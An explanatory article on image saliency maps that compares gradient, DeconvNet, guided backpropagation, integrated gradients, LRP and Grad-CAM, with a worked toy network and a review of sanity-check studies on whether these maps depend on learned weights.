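# Whether explanations that depend on model parameters are more faithful than input-based saliency

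## What a saliency map is computed from

A saliency map, or attribution map, gives each element of an input a score meant to show how much that element matters for a neural network's output. When the input is a photograph, the elements are pixels, and software usually draws the scores as a heatmap the same size as the photograph. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, date the first methods of this sort for image-recognition networks to 2013. Developers use the maps to debug networks, and some hope to use them to justify predictions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan and could also show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction.

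There are now dozens of saliency methods, and they often disagree. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they ranked the features identically. One difference is how much the maps depend on the network's weights, the numbers set during training. Some maps change a great deal when the weights change, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that others look much the same for a trained network and for one with random weights. Researchers dispute whether that makes them bad explanations or explanations of something else.

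### Faithfulness and visual appeal

A saliency map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes. Sarpong and Commey contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is agreement with what a person would mark as important. The two differ whenever a network reaches its answer in a way that a person would not. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite classifiers that miss a cow because it stands on a beach and that find a "herd of sheep" in an empty green landscape. A faithful map of the sheep prediction would highlight the grass, so it would look wrong even though the error was the network's.

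Even a network that uses the object may use only part of it, so a map that fills the object's outline may still be wrong. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over pictures and recorded how the classifier's output changed. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel hurt the prediction more than covering the lettering did. A viewer would probably have accepted either the lettering or the wheel as the explanation.

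Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps for Inception v3, a well-known image classifier, with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using a trained network or training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. It can't explain the network, because it doesn't depend on it, but it can be mistaken for an explanation. They therefore warn that "reliance, solely, on visual assessment can be misleading".

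There is also no known correct map to compare a saliency map against. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that a map has as many unknowns as the input has features, while the prediction gives only one number to fit them to. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experimental test that separated the errors of the network, the errors of the map and the side effects of altering the picture, so they turned to axioms, which are properties that any sensible map ought to have. It therefore helps to know what each map is computed from before asking which maps are faithful.

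### The network

An image classifier takes the numbers that make up a picture and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. Zeiler and Fergus's network takes a crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all, and scores 1,000 classes. A stack of layers computes the scores from the picture, and each layer turns the numbers from the layer below into new numbers.

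A layer mostly computes weighted sums. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and sometimes adds a constant called a bias. During training, a program feeds the network labelled pictures (1.3 million in this case), measures the error, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network applies the same ones to every picture.

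A convolution computes weighted sums by sliding a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the numbers under the grid by the same weights and adds up the products. A filter with −1 on its left side and +1 on its right gives a large value where the image changes from dark to light, left to right, and a value near zero where brightness is uniform. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. Because a convolution amounts to one large matrix multiplication, as Wang and colleagues note, whatever holds below for plain weighted sums also holds for convolutions.

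A saliency map also depends on two operations that have no weights of their own, ReLU and max-pooling. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The record of which units came out positive for a given picture is the ReLU mask. Max-pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood, and the record of where that number was is the pooling switch. Masks and switches vary with the picture and with the weights of the layers below, because those weights help produce the numbers that ReLU and max-pooling act on.

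A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and three hidden units:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

The network has no pooling, and its output is $2h_1+h_2-0.5h_3$. For the input (2, 1), the sums entering the ReLUs are 1, −1 and 3, so the hidden units $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$ are 1, 0 and 3, and the ReLU mask is (on, off, on). The output is 2 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

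### Three backward rules at a ReLU

Most saliency maps come from a backward pass, which starts with the score of one class and works back through the layers to the pixels. The standard version computes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly. Training also uses a backward pass to work out how to change the weights, but the weights stay fixed when computing a saliency map.

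Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced the resulting gradient map for deep image classifiers:

$$\text{gradient map}=\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x},$$

where $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $x$ is the picture. Their reading of it is that the pixels with large derivatives are those that need to change least in order to affect the score most. For colour pictures they keep the largest absolute value among the three colour channels, which throws away the sign.

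At a weighted sum, the backward pass multiplies the signal from above by the same weights that the forward pass used (for a convolution, by the flipped filter). At a max-pooling layer, it sends the signal to the position that held the maximum, which the switch records, and zero to the others. At a ReLU, it lets the signal through only where the unit was on.

Zeiler and Fergus designed DeconvNet to run the network in reverse and reconstruct the pattern that had activated a unit deep inside it. The method repeats three steps: unpool with the switches, rectify, and filter with the flipped filters. They rectified because activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a reconstruction of them should not be negative either. Simonyan and colleagues then showed that these steps match the gradient computation except at the ReLU, where the gradient blocks signals at units that were off, while DeconvNet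 blocks negative signals whether or not the unit was on.

Guided backpropagation applies both conditions. Write $z$ for the number that entered the ReLU on the way up and $s$ for the signal arriving from above on the way down. The bracket $[\,\cdot\,]$ is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. The signal that continues downwards is then

$$\text{gradient: } s\,[z>0]\qquad \text{DeconvNet: } s\,[s>0]\qquad \text{guided: } s\,[z>0]\,[s>0].$$

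Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed the guided rule to stop negative signals, which come from units that lower the activation under study. They also had a practical reason, because their network had no max-pooling and, without switches, DeconvNet produced no sharp, recognisable structure from its higher layers. Guided backpropagation did, and they suggested that the pattern of active ReLUs "substitutes the switches". According to Grün and colleagues, the gradient blocks signals based on information from the lower layers and the picture, DeconvNet based on the signal from the higher layers, and the guided rule based on both.

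In the small network, the signal passed back from the output to the three hidden units consists of the output weights, (2, 1, −0.5).

- The gradient blocks the second unit, which was off, and leaves (2, 0, −0.5). The hidden weights turn this into 2 × (1, −1) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (1.5, −2.5).
- DeconvNet blocks the negative signal at the third unit and leaves (2, 1, 0), which gives 2 × (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (1, −1).
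- Guided backpropagation blocks both and leaves (2, 0, 0), which gives (2, −2).

Here, all three methods start from a signal of 1 at the output. Zeiler and Fergus start from the unit's own activation instead, which rescales the map but doesn't change its pattern.

All three maps use the weights at every weighted sum. In a network built only from weighted sums, ReLUs and max-pooling, the gradient and the guided rule depend on the picture only through masks and switches, and DeconvNet depends on it only through switches. Doubling the small network's input to (4, 2) does not change its mask, so the gradient is still (1.5, −2.5).

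### Maps that multiply by the input

For a linear model, practitioners have long looked at each coefficient multiplied by the value of its feature. Sundararajan and colleagues describe gradient times input as the natural extension to deep networks:

$$\text{gradient times input}_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}.$$

For the small network this is (2 × 1.5, 1 × −2.5) = (3, −2.5). The two scores add up to the output, 0.5, because the network has no biases. In general the sum need not match the output. The picture is now used a second time, as a direct factor, so any input element equal to zero gets a score of zero whatever the weights are.

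A gradient describes the network only at one point, and there it can mislead. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so both the gradient map and gradient times input give the only feature no credit at all, although that feature moved the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input:

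$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The baseline represents the absence of the features, and "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image for pictures. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second. Its average is 0.5, so multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full credit of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

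The scores always add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness, but how they divide that total depends on the baseline $x'$. Sarpong and Commey take the function $x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½. From (1, 0), it gives the second feature the full score of 1, because only that feature changes. Both answers are valid, since they compare the same input with different baselines.

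For the small network with a baseline of (0, 0), the mask stays the same along the whole path, so the average gradient equals the gradient at the end, and integrated gradients also gives (3, −2.5). In a deep network with biases, the masks and switches usually change along the path. The map then depends on the weights through many different mask and switch settings, and on the picture through both those settings and the factor $x_i-x_i'$.

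### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) propagates the output score itself backward through the layers. It divides each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions to that unit. Unit $i$ with activation $x_i$ contributes $x_iw_{ij}$ to unit $j$, where $w_{ij}$ is the weight connecting them. In a ReLU network without biases, this basic rule gives the same map as gradient times input.

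Other members of the family alter the proportions. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived a positive-only rule, also known as the z+ rule:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_i\,w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k\,w_{kj}^+}\,R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. They obtained it by approximating each unit's relevance with a straight-line function, starting from a nearby point at which that relevance is zero. For non-negative activations it is identical to an older LRP setting, α = 1 and β = 0. The activations above a ReLU satisfy that condition. Pixels may not, since programs often shift pixel values so that some are negative, and for the bottom layer they derived a variant that takes the range of possible pixel values into account.

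In the small network, the first hidden unit contributes 2 to the output, the second contributes 0 and the third contributes −1.5. The rule ignores the negative contribution, so it assigns the whole output of 0.5 to the first unit. That unit received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. The rule again counts only the positive part, so the map is (0.5, 0). The second input, which had a large negative score in every map so far, has a score of 0 here.

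Montavon and colleagues found the rule attractive because its scores are never negative and add up to the output. They acknowledged that these two properties don't settle much. Spreading the output evenly over all pixels satisfies both, and so does giving everything to the first pixel of every picture. The rule also sets the proportions in which each unit divides its relevance, but these depend on the weights only in a restricted form. Negative weights drop out, and multiplying all the weights into a unit by ten doesn't change how that unit divides its relevance, because the factor cancels. The activations $x_i$, however, enter at every layer, so the picture can influence the scores at many points.

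The gamma rule, another version of LRP, makes the restriction to positive contributions adjustable. It gives these contributions extra emphasis γ, and *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) notes that it becomes the positive-only rule as γ approaches infinity.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, reasoned that the last convolutional layer offers the best compromise, since its units respond to object parts while still keeping track of where in the picture those parts are. That layer consists of many channels, each a small grid of activations $A^k$. For a chosen class $c$, the method averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get one number per channel, and then adds up the grids with those numbers as coefficients:

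$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big),$$

where $Z$ is the number of positions in the grid. The final ReLU keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. For the networks they used, the result is a coarse map of 14 by 14 cells, and software stretches it to the size of the photograph.

In Grad-CAM, the weights below the last convolutional layer help produce the activations $A^k$, and the weights above it produce the coefficients $\alpha_k^c$. If the network averages each grid and takes a weighted sum, $\alpha_k^c$ is the learned output weight, up to a constant. The picture affects the grids directly and can also affect the coefficients through the masks and switches of the upper layers. The small network has no convolutional layer, so it has no Grad-CAM map.

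### A matter of degree

Each of these maps depends on both the network and the picture. Sarpong and Commey define an attribution method as a rule that takes a model and an input and returns a list of scores. Arras and colleagues observe that methods of this type use exactly the information available at prediction time, which is one input and the trained parameters. The labels "parameter-dependent" and "input-based" are shorthand for how strongly a map responds to a change in the network or in the picture.

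The table gives the small network's five maps for the original case and for three alterations: a different input that gives the same output, a weaker negative weight on the third hidden unit, and a larger weight on the second hidden unit, which is off for the input (2, 1).

| | Input (2, 1) | Input (1, 4) | Input (2, 1), third output weight −0.1 | Input (2, 1), second output weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
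| Output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | (1.5, −2.5) | (−1.5, 0.5) | (1.9, −2.1) | (1.5, −2.5) |
| DeconvNet | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, −2) | (−1, 1) | (2, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −2.5) | (−1.5, 2) | (3.8, −2.1) | (3, −2.5) |
| Positive-only rule | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (1.7, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

Changing the third output weight more than triples the output. The gradient and gradient times input both change. Guided backpropagation does not, because it had already discarded that unit's negative signal. The positive-only map grows with the output but keeps its pattern, and rescaling every map to the same range for display, as Adebayo and colleagues do, would hide that growth.

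DeconvNet gives the strangest results. Its map is the same for both inputs because it depends on the input only through pooling switches, and this network has no pooling. The map also reverses completely when the second output weight changes, although that weight has no effect on the output for (2, 1). Sensitivity to weights is therefore not the same as faithfulness, which depends on whether a map responds to the weights that contributed to the prediction. This example has only three hidden units, so it doesn't show how far the result carries over to networks with millions of weights.

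In a linear model, the gradient map depends only on the weights, while gradient times input can be dominated by the image. The model's score is $S_c=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+b$, with no ReLU masks or pooling switches through which the image could affect the gradient. The gradient map is therefore $w$ for every input, and any change to a weight changes the map by the same amount. Gradient times input is $w_ix_i$. If the image is a white digit on a black background, with black coded as zero, the background scores zero whether the weights are trained or random, and what remains has the shape of the digit, or of whatever part of it has non-zero weights.

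Both maps describe the linear model exactly. A black pixel with a weight of 5 scores 5 in the gradient map because brightening it by one unit would raise the model's output by 5. It scores 0 in the product map because it added nothing to the output for this picture.

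## The case for conditioning the explanation on the image

Zeiler and Fergus used DeconvNet to find out what the units in a network's middle layers respond to. Researchers can display first-layer filters directly because their weights apply to pixels, but weights in higher layers apply to the outputs of other units. One existing method searched for the picture that activates a unit most. Zeiler and Fergus objected that this search needs a careful starting point and gives no information about the unit's invariances, the changes to a picture that don't affect the unit's response. A unit that responds to dogs' faces responds to many different ones, and one ideal picture can't show that range.

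They started from real photographs instead. For each feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter produces, they found the nine strongest activations in a set of validation images. They then kept one activation at a time, set everything else in its layer to zero, and ran the backward pass down to the pixels.

As values are projected back toward the pixels, the pooling switches return each one to the place it came from. Without the switches, the edges of a shape would no longer line up after a few layers. Because the switches come from one photograph, the result "resembles a small piece of the original input image", with each structure weighted by its contribution to the activation. Zeiler and Fergus added that the network had learned to tell classes apart, so the projections should also indicate which parts of the photograph distinguish its class.

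The method revealed patterns that were hard to see in the photographs alone. The nine image patches for one feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections picked out the grass behind the objects. Zeiler and Fergus also used the method to improve an earlier network. Its first-layer filters and second-layer projections showed gaps in the detail it captured and artefacts from moving its filters in steps of four pixels, so they shrank the filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and halved the step. A single network's top-5 error, which is how often the correct class is missing from its five best guesses, fell by 1.7 percentage points.

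To check the projections, they repeated their grey-square test and recorded the activity of the feature map under study. Activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region shown in the projection. This is good evidence that the projection had the right location, but weaker evidence that it was specific to the unit, because they did not compare it with another unit's projection in the same photograph.

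### Networks without pooling

Springenberg and colleagues eliminated the switches by building a network without max-pooling. It shrinks its layers by applying some convolutions only at every second position. It classified ImageNet photographs about as well as a well-known network with pooling (its first guess was wrong 41.2% of the time, against 40.7%). Without switches, DeconvNet's reconstruction of a unit depends only on the weights. They saw this as an opportunity, because such a reconstruction would show what the unit had learned rather than what was in a particular photograph.

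Drawing patterns from the weights alone worked for the first three layers. Each filter gave one clear pattern, and the striped edge detectors that usually appear in a network's first layer appeared in the third. The method failed for higher layers, which Springenberg and colleagues attributed to invariance. A unit in a low layer has little invariance, so the weights are enough to draw the single pattern that activates it. A unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so no single image activates it most. They concluded that a reasonable reconstruction of such a unit has to be conditioned on an input image.

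In the small network with three hidden units, the first unit responds when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, the second responds when $x_2$ is larger, and both raise the output. DeconvNet adds their opposite patterns, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), for every input. If both units had an output weight of 2, the patterns would cancel and the map would be blank, although either unit alone can produce a high output. Guided backpropagation keeps only the unit that was on, so its map reflects which of the two inputs was larger.

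To compare the methods with and without switches, Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their network after training. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with or without switches, while DeconvNet failed completely without them. Adding pooling so late might have put DeconvNet at a disadvantage, so they also tried a network that had pooling from the start, and guided backpropagation still gave cleaner results. They judged the methods by how sharp and recognisable the pictures looked, which does not test faithfulness.

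### Contributions instead of slopes

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They wrote that Zeiler and Fergus's approach reconstructs the input, whereas theirs attempts to reconstruct the classifier's decision. They considered classifiers whose score is positive when an object is present and negative when it is absent. A score of zero is then the point of greatest uncertainty, and an explanation should give the amount by which each pixel moved the score away from zero.

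Critics of gradient-based explanations argue that the gradient cannot explain why a model classified an image as it did. A function's slope at a point has no direct relationship to its value there. The gradient also points towards the nearest local optimum, and if that optimum lies on the same side of the decision boundary as the image, the gradient does not explain what separates the image from one the model is undecided about. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the gradient as an answer to "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than to what makes it a car.

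*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the example of a photograph of a rooster partly hidden by yellow flowers, which a network correctly labels "rooster". A gradient map can highlight the flowers, because changing those pixels to show more of the rooster would probably raise the score. The map would be accurate about the effect of changing the pixels, but it would mislead a user who wants to know why the network recognised the bird, because yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

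LRP's central requirement is conservation, which means that the relevance in each layer must add up to the output score. Bach and colleagues showed that a map can meet this requirement and still get the signs wrong. Suppose two features contribute 3 and −1 to a linear classifier's score of 2. A rule that divides the score by the size of the contributions, ignoring their signs, gives 1.5 and 0.5. Both pairs add up to 2, but the rule makes the second feature appear to support a class that it counted against. Bach and colleagues therefore proposed LRP's basic rule, which divides relevance in proportion to the signed contributions and so depends on the activations the image produces.

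Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, defended this use of activations with the example of bicycles. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles on average, but in some photographs other objects hide them. A network that still recognises the bicycle must have used something else, so an explanation of the average case would be wrong for those photographs.

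They also compared the methods on a network without pooling that classifies handwritten digits. DeconvNet's map for a given class was the same for every image, whereas LRP's map followed the digit when it was slightly rotated. When they looked for evidence that a 3 was a 9, LRP marked the gap at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke closing its loop, as evidence against, and the gap at the lower left as evidence in favour. DeconvNet can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it because it discards negative signals.

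Samek and colleagues took 5,040 photographs from each of three collections and replaced the 100 patches that each method ranked highest with random pixels. The score fell most with LRP's ranking and next most with DeconvNet's. The gradient map came last, and on one collection it did worse than a random ranking. They granted that the gradient addresses a slightly different problem. The test is better suited to the problem LRP addresses, because it destroys patches instead of nudging pixels in the gradient's direction. The LRP rules they used also keep negative contributions, so the result may not hold for the positive-only rule.

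LRP was still meant to depend on the upper layers. Bach and colleagues distinguished it from displaying a network's activations because activations do not depend on the layers above them, whereas LRP starts from the classification score and works down through those layers. Samek and colleagues even expected that "a random classifier will provide random heatmaps". But conservation does not guarantee this. Sarpong and Commey note that, under certain LRP rules, a feature with no influence on the output can still receive relevance.

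### Changing the unit and keeping the image

Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the first serious objection in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016). It also applied to the gradient map for deep image classifiers, which Vedaldi had helped invent. They pointed out that Zeiler and Fergus chose photographs that strongly activate a unit, so each photograph was already typical of the unit before the backward pass began. If the projection of a dog-face unit shows a dog's face, the face could come from the unit or from the photograph.

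Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote the backward pass as a function of two things,

$$\text{map}=\phi^{\dagger}(e,r),$$

where $e$ selects the unit to explain and $r$ is the record of ReLU masks and pooling switches from the forward pass. In ordinary use, a new photograph usually comes with a new unit, and nobody can tell which of the two changed the map. They separated them by running one photograph of a house through AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, and holding $r$ fixed. They then explained the most active unit in a layer, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. They did this for DeconvNet, the gradient map and a method of their own that applies the guided rule at each ReLU.

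The maps barely differed, particularly when the backward pass started from a deep layer. In the deepest layer Mahendran and Vedaldi tried, each unit is the score of one class, so even the choice of class had little visible effect. The gradient and guided maps concentrated on the main object in a photograph whichever class was selected, while DeconvNet's response was nearly uniform across the image. All three methods use the switches and only DeconvNet ignores the masks, so Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that a map needs the masks to single out the object.

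They also compared eight versions of the backward pass to find out what each part of the record contributes. The versions differed in whether they used the masks, used the switches and dropped negative signals. Dropping negative signals contributed most to crisp edges, followed by using the masks, while replacing the switches with a fixed central position made little difference. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) extends this point to the positive-only rule, arguing that filtering out negative signals can align a map more closely with the input.

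Mahendran and Vedaldi trained networks to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's output together with masks, switches or both. Switches alone gave 36% less error than masks alone, and using both reduced the error by a further 15%. The switches thus carry more information about the photograph, even though the masks do more to sharpen the maps. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the masks and switches together to the phase of a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Phase is the position of each wave, and an image with the right phases and random wave heights still has recognisable outlines. Masks and switches likewise record where units responded but not how strongly.

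The evidence that the choice of unit hardly matters is that the maps look alike, but a later measurement conflicts with this for the gradient map. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) used VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, to compute maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs, then measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. Both results may be right, because a noisy map can change at most of its pixels and still concentrate on the same object, which makes the distance large but the visible difference small. The two studies agree on guided backpropagation and DeconvNet.

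The objection also applies to LRP. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) compares several LRP rules on VGG-16. All but the basic rule ranked the pixels almost identically for the predicted class and a second class. The basic rule did respond to the class, but its scores alternated in sign from pixel to pixel. It also did barely better than a random map in a test that perturbs pixels, so a rule that responds to the class can still do poorly on other tests.

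### What the trained lower layers contribute

Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that masks and switches dominate the maps, but those masks and switches depend partly on the trained lower layers. So a defender of image-conditioned maps can accept the result and still hold that the maps reveal something about the trained network.

Mahendran and Vedaldi themselves provided some support for this. They used the maps as the starting point for a program that separates objects from their background, and tested it on 4,276 photographs. Fewer than half of the object categories were among the classes the network had learned. They scored each outline by the area it shared with the true one, divided by the total area the two covered. With AlexNet, the gradient map scored 57%, the guided version 56% and DeconvNet 48%, against 46% for a fixed blob that was the same for every photograph. The masks evidently help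 to locate objects, even unfamiliar ones. But the blob is a weak baseline, because any method that uses the photograph has an advantage over it, with or without trained weights.

Grün and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to four networks of different accuracy and found that the more accurate networks gave more sharply focused maps. They showed this for only two photographs, and the networks differed in design as well as accuracy.

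Nie and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of training. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 up to a chosen layer and left all later layers random. When the whole network was random, the guided map reproduced every fine detail of the photograph, including the background. As more convolutional layers received trained weights, more of the photograph disappeared from the map. They also randomised one layer at a time in an otherwise trained network. A random first layer blurred the map, a random middle layer brought back much of the background, and a random layer near the end of the convolutional part left the map clean. The early layers therefore had the most influence. The main illustration is a single photograph of a cat, but the pattern fits how the guided rule works. A unit that stays off for a patch of background blocks the signal to that patch.

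The guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the dense layers, the last three layers of VGG-16, had trained or random weights. Those layers turn the output of the convolutional layers into class scores, so random weights there make the network's predictions worthless. Defenders of guided backpropagation can claim that it shows the parts of a photograph that the trained convolutional layers respond to, but not, on this evidence, that it explains why the network chose one class over another.

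## The case for requiring dependence on learned weights

Adebayo and colleagues argued that a map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't help anyone debug the network. A network's weights store what it learned in training, so a developer who wants to know why it makes mistakes is looking for something in those weights. A network with random weights has learned nothing. If its map for a photograph looks like the trained network's, the developer could not detect even this fault from the map, let alone a subtler one.

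They also generalize the argument. Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the network or its training data that leave the map unchanged. If an invariance conflicts with what a user needs the map for, the user can reject the method for that purpose without knowing what the correct map would look like. In their example, a network that reads CT scans is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses. If the maps stay the same, the original maps did not explain anything about how scans relate to correct diagnoses.

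The requirement applies to particular uses, and Adebayo and colleagues listed debugging, finding outliers in the training data and explaining which relationship between inputs and outputs the network has learned. They accepted that a map that doesn't depend on the weights might still reflect the network's architecture, the arrangement of its layers. Architecture has effects of its own. For example, a randomly initialised network fitted to a single damaged picture can remove noise or fill in missing parts without seeing any other data. But Adebayo and colleagues would use a map that reflects only the architecture where knowing the architecture is enough, and not elsewhere.

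### Three ways to randomise

The tests borrow an idea from statistics, which is to compare a real result with the result after deliberately destroying the relationship under study. Cascading randomisation destroys the learned weights from the output downwards. For one picture, it works like this:

1. Compute the map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer, which produces the class scores, with random numbers, and compute the map for the same picture again.
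3. Randomise the next layer down as well, compute the map again, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

After the second step, the class scores are already meaningless, but every lower layer still responds to the picture as it did before. A saliency map that stays the same then does not depend on how the network turns its features into a decision.

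For photographs, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. Its five best guesses included the correct class 93.9% of the time. They randomised the network in 17 blocks, redrawing all the filter weights, biases and normalisation values in each. They drew the new values from a truncated normal distribution, then repeated the tests with a uniform distribution and got the same results. They also trained two small networks, one with two convolutional layers and one with only fully connected layers, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On new digits, the convolutional network was right 99.2% of the time and the fully connected one 98.7%.

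Layer-by-layer randomisation replaces the weights of one layer with random values and leaves all the other layers trained. In cascading randomisation, each step adds another randomised layer, so a change in the map at the tenth step could come from the tenth layer or from the combined effect of all the layers randomised so far. Randomising one layer at a time separates these two effects.

Label randomisation changes the training data instead. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a fresh copy of each small network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those pictures. Because the labels were now unrelated to the pictures, the network could only memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on new pictures. They compared its maps for a set of test pictures with those of a network trained on the correct labels. One possible objection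 to the other two tests is that no developer would deploy a network full of random numbers. That objection does not apply here, because both networks were trained and developers do encounter mislabelled data.

They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two are rank correlations, one using the maps' signed values and one using their absolute values, and the results depended heavily on which was used. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local means, variances and covariance, and the fourth measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. To find what unrelated maps would score, they compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. For the gradient map, gradient times input and integrated gradients, all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

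### Which maps changed

The gradient map changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights and when they shuffled the labels. So did the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the picture, and from Grad-CAM, whose maps broke up into disconnected patches when the labels were shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues therefore counted the gradient and Grad-CAM as passing. The evidence for Grad-CAM is less clear, because on Inception v3 the SSIM between its original and randomised maps stayed high, close to the values for the methods that failed.

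Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. They reported that neither method's maps changed in any network they used as they randomised the weights cumulatively, layer by layer, and that the maps barely changed when they randomised single layers. They also gave the example of an Inception v4 network trained to estimate a child's age from a skeletal X-ray. For one X-ray, the network's guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the map produced with completely random weights.

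Guided backpropagation did somewhat better in the label test. Its maps changed visibly when the network had memorised shuffled labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of a digit. The paper's summary describes some methods as independent of both the model and the data, which suggests a worse failure than this one.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. In both methods' maps of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird remained recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. Rank correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, as did SSIM and the edge score, but signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The bird's outline evidently comes from the photograph, while the weights determine which pixels count for or against the class. The label test showed the same pattern, and Adebayo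 and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake the maps of a network trained on shuffled labels for legitimate ones.

### Why random weights can give a sensible-looking map

Adebayo and colleagues tested how much of a product map comes from the image alone by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of the gradient. The image's structure dominated the result, especially for images such as the MNIST digits, where most pixels are zero.

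Integrated gradients behave the same way in a linear model. The model's gradient is $w$ everywhere, so the average along the path from the baseline $x'$ to the picture $x$ is also $w$, and

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\,w_i .$$

With random weights, the gradient map of this model is white noise. Integrated gradients give a noisy version of the picture.

Convolution can make even the plain gradient trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Away from the border, its gradient is

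$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{d}w_d\,a_{p-d},$$

where $p$ is the pixel's position, $d$ runs over the nine offsets from the centre of the filter, $w_d$ is the filter weight at that offset, and $a$ is the ReLU mask, written as 1 for on and 0 for off. For a given filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it were on. In a uniform region, all nine units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge, the pattern of active units is often different, and so is the gradient.

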